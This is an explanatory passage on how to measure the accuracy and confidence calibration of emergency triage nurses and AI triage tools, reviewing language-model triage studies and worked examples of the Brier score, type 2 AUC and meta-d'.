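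A department uses only one cut-off, or a few. Suppose a tool suggests level 2 for anyone whose estimated risk of critical illness is at least 10%. Among 1,000 patients, 50 become critically ill, and 45 of them have scores of 10% or more, so sensitivity is 90%. Another hospital uses the tool on the same kinds of patients, but it records data differently, which halves every score. Of the 45 patients at the first hospital, 20 had scores below 20%. Similar patients at the second hospital score below the cut-off, so sensitivity drops to 25 out of 50, or 50%. The AUC stays the same because halving every score doesn't change the ranking.

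The tool's risk estimates were poorly calibrated at the second hospital. If a tool is well calibrated, about 10% of the patients it gives a 10% risk become critically ill. Studies that report only the AUC can't show whether a tool is well calibrated.

This limits what we can conclude from the meta-analysis that Ashour, El-Banna and colleagues published in October 2026. They pooled four studies of adult emergency patients and found that AI models had an AUC of 0.874 for predicting critical care or deterioration. The AI models' AUCs ranged from 0.860 to 0.894 across the studies, compared with 0.740 to 0.797 for conventional triage. In a new setting, an AI model's AUC would be expected to fall between 0.803 and 0.922. So the models rank patients well, and apparently better than conventional triage, but the AUCs don't show how many critically ill patients a department would miss at its own cut-off.

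Ashour and colleagues rated only one of the 14 prediction-model studies in their wider review at low risk of bias, and poor reporting of calibration was among the main weaknesses. The four pooled studies date from 2018 to 2021, so they contain no evidence about today's language models.

### How accurate the language models are

Narang and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-5-mini on 228,104 visits to two Californian children's hospitals. When it had to pick the more urgent of two children, it agreed with the clinicians' ESI levels 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It agreed with them on 96% of pairs with one child in level 1 and the other in level 5, but on only 65% of pairs from levels 3 and 4, which made up half of all pairs. The 65% is more relevant to triage nurses, because most of their hard choices are between neighbouring levels.

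How the model compared with clinicians depended on which outcome counted as the right answer. When Narang and colleagues used hospital admission, the model picked the correct child 85% of the time, compared with 91% for the clinicians' ESI levels. With length of intensive care or death within 30 days as the standard, the model did at least as well as the ESI levels. They point out that admission partly reflects each hospital's own practices, which a general-purpose model has no information about.

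The model was also biased towards younger children, which was not apparent from the overall figure. When comparing an infant with a teenager, it was right 89% of the time if the infant was more urgent and 52% of the time if the teenager was. The model also had an advantage over a triage nurse, because it read notes that emergency clinicians had written later in the visit.

In January 2026, Ramaswamy and colleagues tested ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health tool for the public, which also ran on a version of GPT-5-mini at the time. For each case, the tool had to choose between monitoring at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, and going to the emergency department now. The researchers made 16 versions of each of the 60 cases by varying details such as the patient's race and whether a friend had played down the symptoms. Jia, Omar and colleagues ran the same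 test on OpenEvidence, which retrieves medical evidence for physicians (*OpenEvidence errs on the safe side*, 2026).

On cases with a single right answer, ChatGPT Health was correct 66% of the time and OpenEvidence 71%. They differed much more on emergencies, of which ChatGPT Health undertriaged 51.6% and OpenEvidence 12.5%. Both recommended a doctor's visit for about two-thirds of the patients who could have stayed at home. OpenEvidence declined to choose a triage level in 6.8% of all its responses, which Jia and colleagues excluded when calculating its accuracy.

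The 51.6% comes from just two illnesses, a worsening asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). In an extra test with strokes, severe allergic reactions and two other textbook emergencies, ChatGPT Health gave 128 responses and undertriaged in none of them. OpenAI told Pulse, a publication for British health professionals, that the study didn't reflect how people typically use the tool and that the company continuously updates the model.

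In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues gave the basic version of each case to six newer models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. With the original prompts, the models' answers were acceptable 81.8% of the time, compared with 80.0% for ChatGPT Health on the same versions, and the models undertriaged the emergencies in 17% of responses. The undertriage rate was 50% when the researchers rewrote the cases in a patient's words and let the models answer freely, and 21% when they asked for a single letter in reply to the same rewritten cases.

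Every free-text answer that counted as undertriage was recorded as "within 24 to 48 hours", but the models typically advised the patient to be seen that day, and to go to the emergency department if a home test result was bad or the test couldn't be done. A clinician who read the full advice might have good reason to be confident in it, but a study that coded it as a single letter would record her as confident in a wrong answer.

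Newer models have since replaced GPT-5-mini and all seven models in the Greek comparison. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested some of these newer models on written questions about breathing problems.

ChatGPT-5.5 chose exactly the right level in 77.3% of its responses, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 70.7% and Grok 4.1 in 63.3%. On high-risk questions, they undertriaged 8%, 16% and 22% of the time, respectively. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* (Cai, Bi and colleagues, 2026) tested even newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and DeepSeek V4, on 50 written cases. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have already released successors to these models too.

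The newer models are probably better at triage, but comparing these scores with the Greek ones can't show by how much. Someone who writes a case has already decided which facts matter and stated them clearly, whereas the Greek records sometimes lacked even vital signs. A hospital considering a late-2026 model would learn more by testing it on a few hundred of its own past visits.

### Decisions without an agreed answer

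In one of Ramaswamy and colleagues' emergency cases, a 36-year-old man with asthma is still wheezing after using his rescue inhaler four times, but he can speak in full sentences. Their three physicians decided he should go to the emergency department immediately. The physician who audited answers for Fraile Navarro and colleagues didn't think that was the only defensible choice. This case accounted for 28 of ChatGPT Health's 33 undertriaged emergency responses. Without it, the undertriage rate would have been 5 out of 32, or 16%.

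The same physician reviewed 15 especially contentious answers and chose a level within the test's accepted range for only six. This was one doctor's opinion on a deliberately difficult sample, but it shows that some of what a test counts as tool error is disagreement between doctors.

Researchers can allow for this by accepting more than one answer. Ramaswamy and colleagues accepted two neighbouring triage levels for half of their cases. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, counting acceptable answers as well as exact ones raised ChatGPT-5.5's score for the same advice from 77.3% to 88.7%.

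Disagreement among experts about the right triage level is a worse problem when a study measures confidence. Suppose ten trusted experts review a patient, and six choose level 3 while four choose level 2. A nurse enters level 3 and says there is a 60% chance that she is correct. If the study uses the majority's answer, she was right. If it accepts both levels, she was certain to be right and should have said 100%. If it hired only one expert, who happened to be one of the four who chose level 2, she was wrong.

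If the experts disagree about how likely the patient is to get worse, researchers could help resolve the disagreement by following similar patients and counting how many get worse. But the experts may all agree that the risk is 4% and disagree about whether that justifies moving this patient ahead of others in the waiting room, which no outcome can settle. Researchers can still report how the experts split on these cases and check whether nurses found them more ambiguous than others. They should leave these cases out of any calculation of whether the nurses' confidence was justified.

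## Calculating how well confidence matches accuracy

Once researchers have asked nurses for their confidence and chosen a reference standard, they know how sure each nurse said she was about each decision and whether she was right. Psychologists and weather forecasters have developed several ways to measure how well the two match. These measures can lead to opposite conclusions about the same nurses, so it helps to calculate all of them from one set of numbers.

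In a hypothetical emergency department, nurses decide whether each patient should go ahead of the queue (ESI levels 1 and 2) or can wait (levels 3 to 5). After each decision, the nurse rates the chance that it is correct as 50%, 70% or 90%. The nurses do this for 200 patients without an AI triage tool and 200 similar patients with one, and an expert panel provides the right answers. The department picked patients near the border between levels 2 and 3, so the nurses are right only about two-thirds of the time.

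| Stated confidence | Correct without the tool | Share correct | Correct with the tool | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30 of 60 | 50% | 12 of 20 | 60% |
| 70% | 52 of 80 | 65% | 39 of 60 | 65% |
| 90% | 50 of 60 | 83% | 82 of 120 | 68% |
| All decisions | 132 of 200 | 66% | 133 of 200 | 66.5% |

With the tool, the nurses say 90% twice as often, and they get one more patient right.

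### The overconfidence gap

The simplest measure compares two averages:

overconfidence gap = mean stated confidence − share of decisions that are correct

Without the tool, mean confidence is (60 × 50 + 80 × 70 + 60 × 90) ÷ 200 = 70%. The nurses are right 66% of the time, so the gap is 70 − 66 = 4 percentage points. With the tool, mean confidence is (20 × 50 + 60 × 70 + 120 × 90) ÷ 200 = 80%. The nurses are right 66.5% of the time, so the gap is 80 − 66.5 = 13.5 points. A negative gap would mean the nurses were underconfident.

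Because the gap is an average, overconfidence and underconfidence cancel out. The nurse in the earlier example was 100% sure about five patients but right about only three, and 60% sure about five others but right about all of them. The nurse's gap is therefore zero.

### The calibration curve

A calibration curve shows how accuracy varies with confidence, which the overall gap between the two does not. It plots stated confidence on the horizontal axis and the share of correct decisions on the vertical axis, with one point for each level of confidence. If the nurses are perfectly calibrated, every point lies on the diagonal, so decisions made with 70% confidence are correct 70% of the time. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence.

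Without the tool, the nurses' accuracy at the three confidence levels is 50%, 65% and 83%, close to the diagonal. With it, their accuracy is 60%, 65% and 68%, so the line is nearly flat. Most of the 13.5-point gap comes from the 120 decisions at 90% confidence, where the nurses overstate their accuracy by almost 22 percentage points.

Points based on fewer decisions are less reliable. With 60 decisions, luck can easily move the share correct by 9 percentage points either way, so 83% isn't strong evidence that nurses without the tool are overconfident when they report 90% confidence. For the 20 decisions made with the tool at 50% confidence, luck could account for about 20 points, so the apparent underconfidence means very little. The shortfall of 22 points across 120 decisions is much too large for luck to explain.

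If nurses can enter any whole number from 0 to 100, few decisions will share the same number, so the analyst has to group them into ranges such as 50–59% and 60–69%. Narrow ranges make the curve jump around, and wide ones can hide a real bend in it.

### The Brier score

Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a way to score rain forecasts that gave forecasters no reason to say anything but what they believed. In the version that most studies now use, each decision gets a penalty, and the Brier score is the mean penalty:

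penalty = (stated confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the decision was correct and 0 if it was wrong

A nurse who says she is 90% confident gets a penalty of 0.01 if she is right and 0.81 if she is wrong. At 70% confidence the penalties are 0.09 and 0.49, and at 50% the penalty is 0.25 either way.

Exaggerating confidence increases the expected penalty. If a nurse believes she has a 70% chance of being right and says so, her expected penalty is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If she says 90% instead, it is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25.

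Without the tool, the penalties add up to 15.0 for the decisions at 50% confidence, 18.4 for those at 70% (52 × 0.09 + 28 × 0.49) and 8.6 for those at 90% (50 × 0.01 + 10 × 0.81). The total is 42.0, and dividing by the 200 decisions gives a Brier score of 0.210. With the tool, the sums are 5.0, 13.8 and 31.6, for a total of 50.4 and a Brier score of 0.252. The 38 wrong decisions at 90% confidence account for 30.8 of the 50.4.

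Brier's original formula adds the penalties for "rain" and "no rain", so its scores range from 0 to 2 and would be 0.420 and 0.504 here. Scores from two studies can be compared directly only if both used the same version.

### Splitting the Brier score

A rise from 0.210 to 0.252 doesn't show what went wrong. The meteorologist Allan Murphy found in 1973 that the score splits into three parts, and Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, sets them out compactly:

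Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

- Reliability measures calibration. For each level of confidence, take the difference between the share correct and the stated confidence, square it, and multiply by the share of all decisions made at that level. Then add up the results. Despite the name, a lower number is better.
- Resolution measures how much accuracy varies between levels of confidence. The calculation is the same, except that it uses the difference between the share correct at that level and the share correct overall. Higher is better.
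- Uncertainty is the overall share correct times the overall share wrong. It depends only on accuracy, not on what the nurses said about their confidence.

Without the tool:

reliability = 0.3 × (0.50 − 0.50)² + 0.4 × (0.65 − 0.70)² + 0.3 × (0.833 − 0.90)² = 0.0023

resolution = 0.3 × (0.50 − 0.66)² + 0.4 × (0.65 − 0.66)² + 0.3 × (0.833 − 0.66)² = 0.0167

uncertainty = 0.66 × 0.34 = 0.2244

With the tool:

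reliability = 0.1 × (0.60 − 0.50)² + 0.3 × (0.65 − 0.70)² + 0.6 × (0.683 − 0.90)² = 0.0299

resolution = 0.1 × (0.60 − 0.665)² + 0.3 × (0.65 − 0.665)² + 0.6 × (0.683 − 0.665)² = 0.0007

uncertainty = 0.665 × 0.335 = 0.2228

The parts add up to 0.2100 and 0.2520, as they should. About two-thirds of the rise comes from worse calibration, and nearly all the rest comes from resolution falling almost to zero. A nurse who gave a confidence of 66.5% for every patient would have scored 0.2228, which is better than the 0.2520 for the real ratings with the tool.

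Siegert shows that the reliability term is also how much the score would improve if the analyst replaced each stated confidence with the share correct at that level. Reading every "90%" as 68%, and correcting the other two levels in the same way, would lower the score with the tool from 0.252 to 0.222. But *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* warns that such a calculation is too optimistic, because some of the pattern it corrects is due to chance and won't repeat with the next 200 patients. A smaller problem is that the three parts no longer add up exactly to the score when whole-number percentages are grouped.

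### The type 2 area under the curve

The type 2 area under the curve (AUC) measures confidence discrimination. It works like the AUC of a risk model, but with decisions in place of patients and confidence in place of the risk score. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct decision has a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A nurse whose ratings are unrelated to her accuracy gets 0.5, and one who rates every correct decision above every wrong one gets 1.

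Without the tool, there are 132 correct decisions and 68 wrong ones, which makes 132 × 68 = 8,976 pairs.

- The 52 correct decisions at 70% beat the 30 wrong ones at 50%, which gives 1,560 wins.
- The 50 correct decisions at 90% beat the 58 wrong ones at 50% or 70%, which gives 2,900 wins.
- Pairs at the same level number 30 × 30 + 52 × 28 + 50 × 10 = 2,856, and half of that is 1,428.

The type 2 area is (1,560 + 2,900 + 1,428) ÷ 8,976 = 0.66. With the tool, there are 133 × 67 = 8,911 pairs, of which 39 × 8 + 82 × 29 = 2,690 are wins and 4,031 are ties. The area is then (2,690 + 2,015.5) ÷ 8,911 = 0.53, so the nurses' ratings have become almost useless for finding their mistakes.

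Fleming and Lau (2014) describe the same calculation as a curve in *How to measure metacognition* (metacognition is the ability to judge one's own thinking). If only 90% counts as "high confidence", the nurses without the tool were highly confident in 38% of their correct decisions and 15% of their wrong ones. If 70% counts too, the figures are 77% and 56%. Plotting these pairs, with correct decisions on the vertical axis and wrong ones on the horizontal, and joining them to the bottom-left and top-right corners gives a curve with an area of 0.66 beneath it. With the tool, the pairs are 62% and 57%, then 91% and 88%, and the curve barely rises above the diagonal.

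Many studies report a plain correlation between confidence and accuracy instead. Fleming and Lau advise against this because the correlation changes when people become more or less inclined to give high ratings, even if their insight into their errors stays the same. In theory the type 2 area doesn't have this problem, but *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* (Rahnev, 2025) found that it also rose moderately when people's ratings were shifted upwards.

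Short scales can also hide differences in confidence. With the tool, 120 of the 200 ratings are at the highest level. Some nurses might have said 95% for one patient and 85% for another if the form had let them, and the area would then have been higher.

### Good calibration without good discrimination, and the reverse

A nurse who reports 66% confidence for every patient and is right 66% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but her type 2 area is only 0.5.

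Servajean and Servajean (2026) describe the opposite case in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, where someone says 100% whenever they are right and 99% whenever they are wrong. Their type 2 area is a perfect 1 because every correct decision has a higher rating than every wrong one. But if they are right 66% of the time, their overconfidence gap is 34 points. A department that knew about this habit could catch every error by rechecking the decisions rated 99%, but a doctor who didn't know about it would take "99%" at face value.

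Calibration can improve while discrimination stays the same, because discrimination depends only on the order of the ratings, whereas calibration depends on their values. If a manager subtracted 13.5 points from every rating made with the tool, the 13.5-point gap would fall to zero, but the order of the ratings, and therefore the area of 0.53, wouldn't change. Arithmetic can often correct poor calibration, at least for a while, but it can't add a distinction between right and wrong decisions that the nurses didn't make in their ratings.

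This is also why a five-point agreement scale can show discrimination even though it can't show calibration. If the invented nurses had ticked "unsure", "fairly sure" and "very sure" instead of 50%, 70% and 90%, the areas would still be 0.66 and 0.53.

### What 4,095 judgements by laypeople show

Kopka, Feufel and colleagues (2022), in *The Triage Capability of Laypersons*, analysed real ratings on a scale labelled in words. In March 2020, 91 Americans with no medical training each read 45 short written cases online. For each case, they chose between emergency care, non-emergency care and self-care without the help of a tool, then said how certain they were. The patients were invented and the participants untrained, so the results can't show how well nurses recognise their own errors, but the task, as in triage, was to judge urgency from limited information.

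| Certainty | Correct | Incorrect | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very uncertain | 24 | 34 | 41.4% |
| Rather uncertain | 354 | 302 | 53.9% |
| Rather certain | 1,145 | 886 | 56.4% |
| Very certain | 969 | 381 | 71.8% |
| All | 2,492 | 1,603 | 60.9% |

Accuracy rises at every step. The type 2 area takes the same three counts as before:

- pairs: 2,492 × 1,603 = 3,994,676
- wins: 354 × 34 + 1,145 × 336 + 969 × 1,222 = 1,580,874
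- ties: 1,491,383, half of which is 745,691.5

The area is (1,580,874 + 745,691.5) ÷ 3,994,676 = 0.58, so certainty predicted accuracy only weakly. Rechecking every judgement that a participant called "rather uncertain" or "very uncertain" would have found 21% of the errors by rechecking 17% of the judgements, which is only slightly better than picking judgements at random. Participants rated the other 79% of errors "rather certain" or "very certain".

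Doubt was slightly more useful for catching undertriage, the dangerous kind of error. Participants were certain in 82% of their overtriage errors and 75% of their undertriage errors, so rechecking the decisions they were not certain about would have caught a quarter of the undertriage errors.

The overconfidence gap in these data would depend on how the analyst converted the labels into percentages. Setting the four labels to 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% gives a mean confidence of 78.5% and a gap of nearly 18 points. Setting them to 40%, 50%, 60% and 70% gives a gap of less than 1 point.

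### Several people in one calculation

The figure of 0.58 comes from pooling the decisions of all 91 people, which can be misleading. Suppose one nurse says 90% for each of her 100 patients and gets 80 right, while a colleague says 70% for each of hers and gets 60 right. Neither nurse's confidence distinguishes her right decisions from her wrong ones, so each has a type 2 area of 0.5. But their 200 decisions together have an area of 0.62, because the more confident nurse is also more often right.

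Pooling nurses' decisions can also lower the figure. If the more accurate nurse is the more cautious one, her correct decisions at 70% confidence will rank below her colleague's errors at 90%, even if each nurse tends to be less confident when she is wrong.

The remedy is to calculate an area for each person and average the areas, but this takes many decisions per person. Someone who gets everything right, or everything wrong, has no pairs of right and wrong answers to compare and therefore no area. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), an experiment on how language-model assistants affect people's own abilities, calculated individual areas on a short final test. The mean was 0.75 among people who had worked without AI and 0.70 among those who had worked with it and received no other support. These means exclude 64 of the 146 people in the first group and 63 of the 137 in the second, because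 their answers were all right or all wrong. The differences between the experiment's five groups were no larger than chance could explain.

Rahnev recommends at least 100 decisions per person. When he split each person's decisions in half and compared the results, the measures were consistent for samples of 100 decisions but not for samples of 50. A triage study might therefore need to score each nurse's decisions over several shifts.

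### Easier patients make discrimination look better

A nurse who tosses a coin for every patient will be right about half the time, but however self-aware she is, she has no basis for giving her correct decisions higher confidence ratings than her errors. When a nurse assesses her patients instead, easier patients mean that more of her errors come from the few unclear cases, where she also has reason to feel unsure. Her type 2 area therefore rises even if she is no better at judging herself.

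Rahnev measured the size of this effect in three existing experiments, in which a total of 970 people made two-choice judgements about simple images and rated their confidence. The type 2 area was much higher in all three when the images were easier to tell apart. The average difference was more than two standard deviations; 0.8 is conventionally considered large.

This matters whenever accuracy differs between the groups being compared. If a good tool raises nurses' accuracy from 66% to 85%, their type 2 area should rise too, even if they are no better at noticing their mistakes. A hospital with simpler cases will also tend to look better than one with harder cases. In the invented department, accuracy is almost the same in both conditions, so the fall from 0.66 to 0.53 needs another explanation.

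None of this is a problem for a charge nurse deciding whom to recheck, because she wants to know whether a low confidence rating points to an error among her own department's patients. The correction is for researchers who want to compare people's insight across tasks or conditions that differ in difficulty.

### Meta-d' and its ratio to d'

Maniscalco and Lau (2012), in *A signal detection theoretic approach for estimating metacognitive sensitivity from confidence ratings*, devised the best-known correction. It starts with d' (pronounced "d-prime"), which measures how well a person tells two kinds of case apart:

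d' = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of urgent patients whom nurses call urgent, and the false alarm rate is the share of non-urgent patients whom they call urgent. The function z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. If half the patients in the example are urgent and the nurses are equally accurate with urgent and non-urgent patients, d' without the tool is z(0.66) − z(0.34) = 0.41 + 0.41 = 0.82. With the tool, d' is 0.85.

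The formula is based on a simple model of how a nurse decides. Each patient gives her an impression of urgency. Impressions of non-urgent patients follow a bell curve, and those of urgent patients follow a curve of the same shape that is d' standard deviations higher. She says "urgent" if the impression is above her cut-off, and her confidence depends on how far from the cut-off it falls. The model predicts that an ideal observer, who bases each rating on exactly this distance, would have a type 2 area of about 0.63 at 66% accuracy and 0.80 at 84%.

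Calculating meta-d' reverses this reasoning, working back from the nurses' confidence ratings to the d' that an ideal observer would need to produce them. A computer tries different values until the predicted ratings fit the real ones as closely as possible. Dividing meta-d' by the actual d' gives the ratio, often called the M-ratio. A ratio of 1 means that confidence distinguishes right from wrong decisions as well as the model allows. Fleming and Lau interpret a ratio of 0.7 to mean that 30% of the evidence is lost between the decision and the rating.

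In the example, meta-d' is about 1.1 without the tool and 0.25 with it, so the ratio falls from about 1.3 to 0.3, which agrees with the type 2 area. The 1.3 is probably above 1, the most an ideal observer should achieve, because the model treats all patients as equally difficult when some are plainly harder than others. Nurses who give low ratings to the hard cases will then seem to know more than should be possible under the model. Rahnev warns against reading much into ratios above 1 for this reason. He also advises aiming for a d' above 1, or roughly 69% accuracy, because dividing by a small d' makes the ratio unstable. The nurses in this example fall short of that level.

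The ratio and the type 2 area can rank models in opposite orders. Servajean and Servajean had three language models do simple two-choice tasks on sentences and rate their confidence. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp had a higher type 2 area when judging whether sentences were positive or negative than Mistral-Medium-2508 had when judging whether sentences came from speech or writing, but Mistral had the higher ratio. DeepSeek's confidence ratings were better at separating its right answers from its wrong ones mainly because its task was easier.

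The correction works fairly well overall. In Rahnev's three experiments, the ratio fell only slightly as the task got easier. However, the ratio is a poor way to rank individuals. In the one experiment he could use to check this, people's ratios on different days agreed only weakly, even with 400 decisions a day.

### When the model doesn't fit

Meta-d' assumes bell-shaped evidence, which triage may not always provide. For example, a nurse who either remembers the rule for a type of injury or has to guess will have very high or very low confidence, with little in between. *Information-Theoretic Measures of Metacognition* (Meyen, Göppert and colleagues, 2025) calculates how much a person's answer and confidence together could reveal about the truth when the person is right 70% of the time. The result is 0.18 bits with bell-shaped evidence and 0.40 bits for someone who either knows or guesses,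 where one bit would settle a question with two equally likely answers. Meta-d' would suggest that the person who knows or guesses has exceptional insight, although the difference comes from the kind of task.

The measure also assumes that the decision and the rating are based on the same evidence. If a nurse enters a triage level, sees the tool's suggestion and then rates her confidence, the rating may reflect information she didn't have when she decided.

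The main limitation of meta-d' is that it needs a choice between two options, and the ESI has five levels. Researchers can reduce the levels to "urgent" and "not urgent", as in the example, but this hides errors between levels 3 and 4. *metasignal* (Ranjan, Makwana and Sokratous, 2026) offers a free program that calculates all 17 measures Rahnev tested, but only for two-choice tasks. Some researchers have instead relabelled the answers to open questions as "correct" and "incorrect" and used those labels in the formula. An earlier version of *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) did this, but Cacioli withdrew the results because d' and meta-d' then come from the same table, so their ratio is bound to be close to 1.

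Cacioli replaced the ratio with a measure that Dayan (2023), in *Metacognitive Information Theory*, had proposed, which works for any number of options. It asks how much a confidence rating reduces uncertainty about whether the decision was right:

share of uncertainty removed = (uncertainty before seeing the rating − average uncertainty after seeing it) ÷ uncertainty before

For a proportion correct p, uncertainty is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p), which is 1 bit when p is 50% and 0 when p is 0% or 100%. Without the tool, the nurses' ratings reduce uncertainty from 0.925 to 0.869 bits, a drop of 6%. With the tool, they reduce it from 0.920 to 0.918, a drop of 0.2%. Randomly shuffling the 200 ratings would typically produce a drop of about 0.8%, so the ratings made with the tool contain no detectable information about accuracy.

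Cacioli's paper also shows that results depend heavily on the reference standard. It compared how informative four language models' confidence was on factual questions, using a program to mark the answers. The program missed 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's, mostly because it didn't recognise a right answer within a longer sentence. After Cacioli corrected the marking, the model whose confidence had seemed the most informative dropped to third. A triage study that marks good decisions as errors could produce similarly misleading results, whichever formula it uses.

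### Which measure answers which question

| Question | Measure | Rating scale needed | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are nurses surer than their accuracy justifies, on average? | Overconfidence gap | Percentages | 4 points | 13.5 points |
| When a nurse says 90%, how often is she right? | Calibration curve | Percentages | 83% | 68% |
| How close are the stated percentages to what happened? | Brier score | Percentages | 0.210 | 0.252 |
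| Would low ratings help us find the wrong decisions? | Type 2 area | Any ordered scale | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| Do nurses know their errors as well as their accuracy allows? | Meta-d' ÷ d' | Any ordered scale, with a two-option decision | about 1.3 | about 0.3 |

A hospital can calculate the first four measures in a spreadsheet. If it can report only two, the overconfidence gap and the type 2 area are a good choice because neither can replace the other. The Brier score is useful for comparing two sets of ratings on the same patients, but it also improves when accuracy rises well above 50%, so a better score doesn't necessarily mean that nurses have become better at judging their own decisions. The ratio is worth the extra work mainly when accuracy differs a lot between the conditions and each nurse has made enough decisions to estimate it reliably.

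## Setting up a comparison with and without the tool

If nurses who use an AI triage tool are overconfident, the tool may not be the cause, because they may have been just as overconfident before they had it. A hospital therefore has to measure confidence and accuracy both with and without the tool. Everything else has to stay the same in the two conditions, which is hard to arrange.

### How sure staff are without a tool

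In *Nurses' accuracy and self-perceived ability using the Emergency Severity Index triage tool*, Jordi, Grossmann and colleagues (2015) had 69 triage nurses at four Swiss hospitals assign ESI levels to 30 practice cases from the ESI handbook. The nurses got 59.6% of the levels right, undertriaged 26.8% and overtriaged 13.6%. They did worst with the sickest patients, choosing the right level for only 42.8% of the level 1 cases. Even so, 54 of the 69 (78%) said afterwards that they were confident or very confident that their answers were correct, and 59 (85.5%) said the same about their triage decisions in daily practice.

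The difference between 78% and 59.6% doesn't measure overconfidence, because 78% is the share of nurses who said they were confident and 59.6% is the share of decisions that were correct. A confident nurse might have guessed that she got 18 of the 30 cases right, which would have been accurate. Each nurse also gave only one rating for all 30 cases, so nobody can tell whether she was more confident about the ones she got right. Still, most of these nurses felt confident about a test on which they got about two in five answers wrong. One reason may be that they tended to agree with each other. A nurse who asks a colleague for a second opinion will usually get the same answer as her own, whether or not it is correct.

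In *The effect of clinical experience, judgment task difficulty and time pressure*, Yang, Thompson and Bland (2012) used a mannequin and a vital-signs monitor to simulate 25 patients, all based on real emergency admissions to an English hospital. Nursing students, ward nurses and critical care nurses judged whether each patient was at risk of a critical event, such as death or a move to intensive care, and rated their confidence in each judgment from 0 to 100.

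| Participants | Share correct | Mean confidence | Overconfidence gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34 experienced nurses | 73.5% | 80.1% | 6.6 points |
| 63 nursing students | 73.7% | 72.7% | −1.1 points |

The experienced nurses, who had worked for 12 years on average, were 7 points more confident than the students but no more accurate. They were also no better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. A hospital that gives the tool to its senior nurses and compares them with its junior nurses could easily mistake the difference in confidence for an effect of the tool.

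Both groups were overconfident about the 8 difficult patients and underconfident about the 17 easier ones, a pattern known as the hard-easy effect. Some of this was unavoidable, because Yang and colleagues classed a patient as difficult when a standard warning score did not match the patient's outcome. A nurse who read the vital signs sensibly would tend to be wrong about such a patient and have no reason to doubt herself. Because of the hard-easy effect, the patients nurses triage with the tool have to be about as difficult as those they triage without it. Otherwise the overconfidence gap will change even if the tool makes no difference.

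Doctors' confidence can be just as uninformative. In *Insights into diagnostic errors in endocrinology*, physicians' median confidence was 8 out of 10 both for the 60 cases they solved and for the 51 they didn't. For the medical interns in *Impact of performance and information feedback on medical interns' confidence–accuracy calibration*, differences in confidence accounted for 18% of the variation in accuracy on easy cases and 2% on difficult ones.

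These were all written or simulated cases. With real patients, doctors' doubts do seem somewhat informative. Ackfeld, Guechi and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic Discrepancies Between Emergency Department Assessment and Internal Medicine Discharge Diagnosis*, followed 515 patients whom a Swiss emergency department admitted to a medical ward. Reviewers judged that 10.1% had left the department with a wrong or missed diagnosis. The odds of such an error were 1.42 times as high for each extra point of difficulty the emergency physician reported on a five-point scale. The physicians were judging a diagnosis after tests, not urgency on arrival, so a triage nurse's doubts might be more or less informative.

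A hospital can't get its baseline from old notes. In *The diagnostic certainty levels of junior clinicians*, Chen, Nagendran and colleagues (2021) looked at 420 cases in which junior doctors in London had recorded a single working diagnosis for a newly admitted patient. In 74% of them, the doctor wrote nothing to indicate uncertainty. That could mean the doctor was certain, or only that doctors there don't usually record uncertainty.

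The baseline should also separate undertriage from overtriage. Triage nurses interviewed for *Assessments Under Pressure* said that when they felt unsure, they sometimes rated a patient as more urgent than necessary to relieve their anxiety. If a tool only reassures these nurses, their overtriage could fall even though they know nothing more about their patients. They might also become less cautious with patients who need that caution.

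### The second-look problem

The simplest comparison is to have nurses triage some patients, then show them the tool's suggestions and let them revise their answers. But the nurses then see every patient twice, and people may change their minds on a second look even without the tool.

*The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues, 2026) reports a comparison of this kind with ten radiology residents in Romania. The residents read mammograms of 223 breasts, rated how suspicious each one looked on a five-level scale called BI-RADS, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Four weeks later they read the same images again, this time with an AI system's assessment and their own earlier answers. The task differs from triage, since the residents had detailed images and no patients waiting, but the classification influences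 who gets a biopsy.

The residents changed their classification in 9.7% of the 2,230 readings and their confidence in 19.2%. Confidence rose in 372 readings and fell in 57, and average confidence rose from 3.95 to 4.16. Exact agreement with two expert radiologists went from 46.6% to 47.6%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the residents recognised more of the breasts that the experts had put in the two most suspicious levels, up from 72.0% to 82.3%.

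We can't tell how much of the residents' 0.21-point rise in confidence came from the AI, because no group read the images a second time without it. Cîrlig and colleagues acknowledge that repeat reading, a few more weeks of learning, or seeing their own earlier answers could account for some of the rise. Suppose the residents' confidence would have risen by 0.15 points on a second reading without AI. Then the AI would be responsible for only 0.06 points of the rise.

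The residents' own explanations don show whether their confidence changed because of the AI or because they looked a second time. In 325 readings they changed only their confidence, and for 271 of these they said they trusted the AI over their initial judgement. But the form offered only three reasons: the AI had highlighted something they overlooked, they trusted the AI, or "other/unclear". It had no specific option for residents who simply felt surer after a second look.

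The direction of the changes is better evidence that the AI had some influence. When it found nothing, residents lowered their suspicion 67 times and raised it 12 times. When it rated an image highly suspicious, they raised their suspicion 63 times and lowered it 3 times. A careful second look alone could produce part of this pattern, since the AI tends to give higher ratings to images that warrant suspicion.

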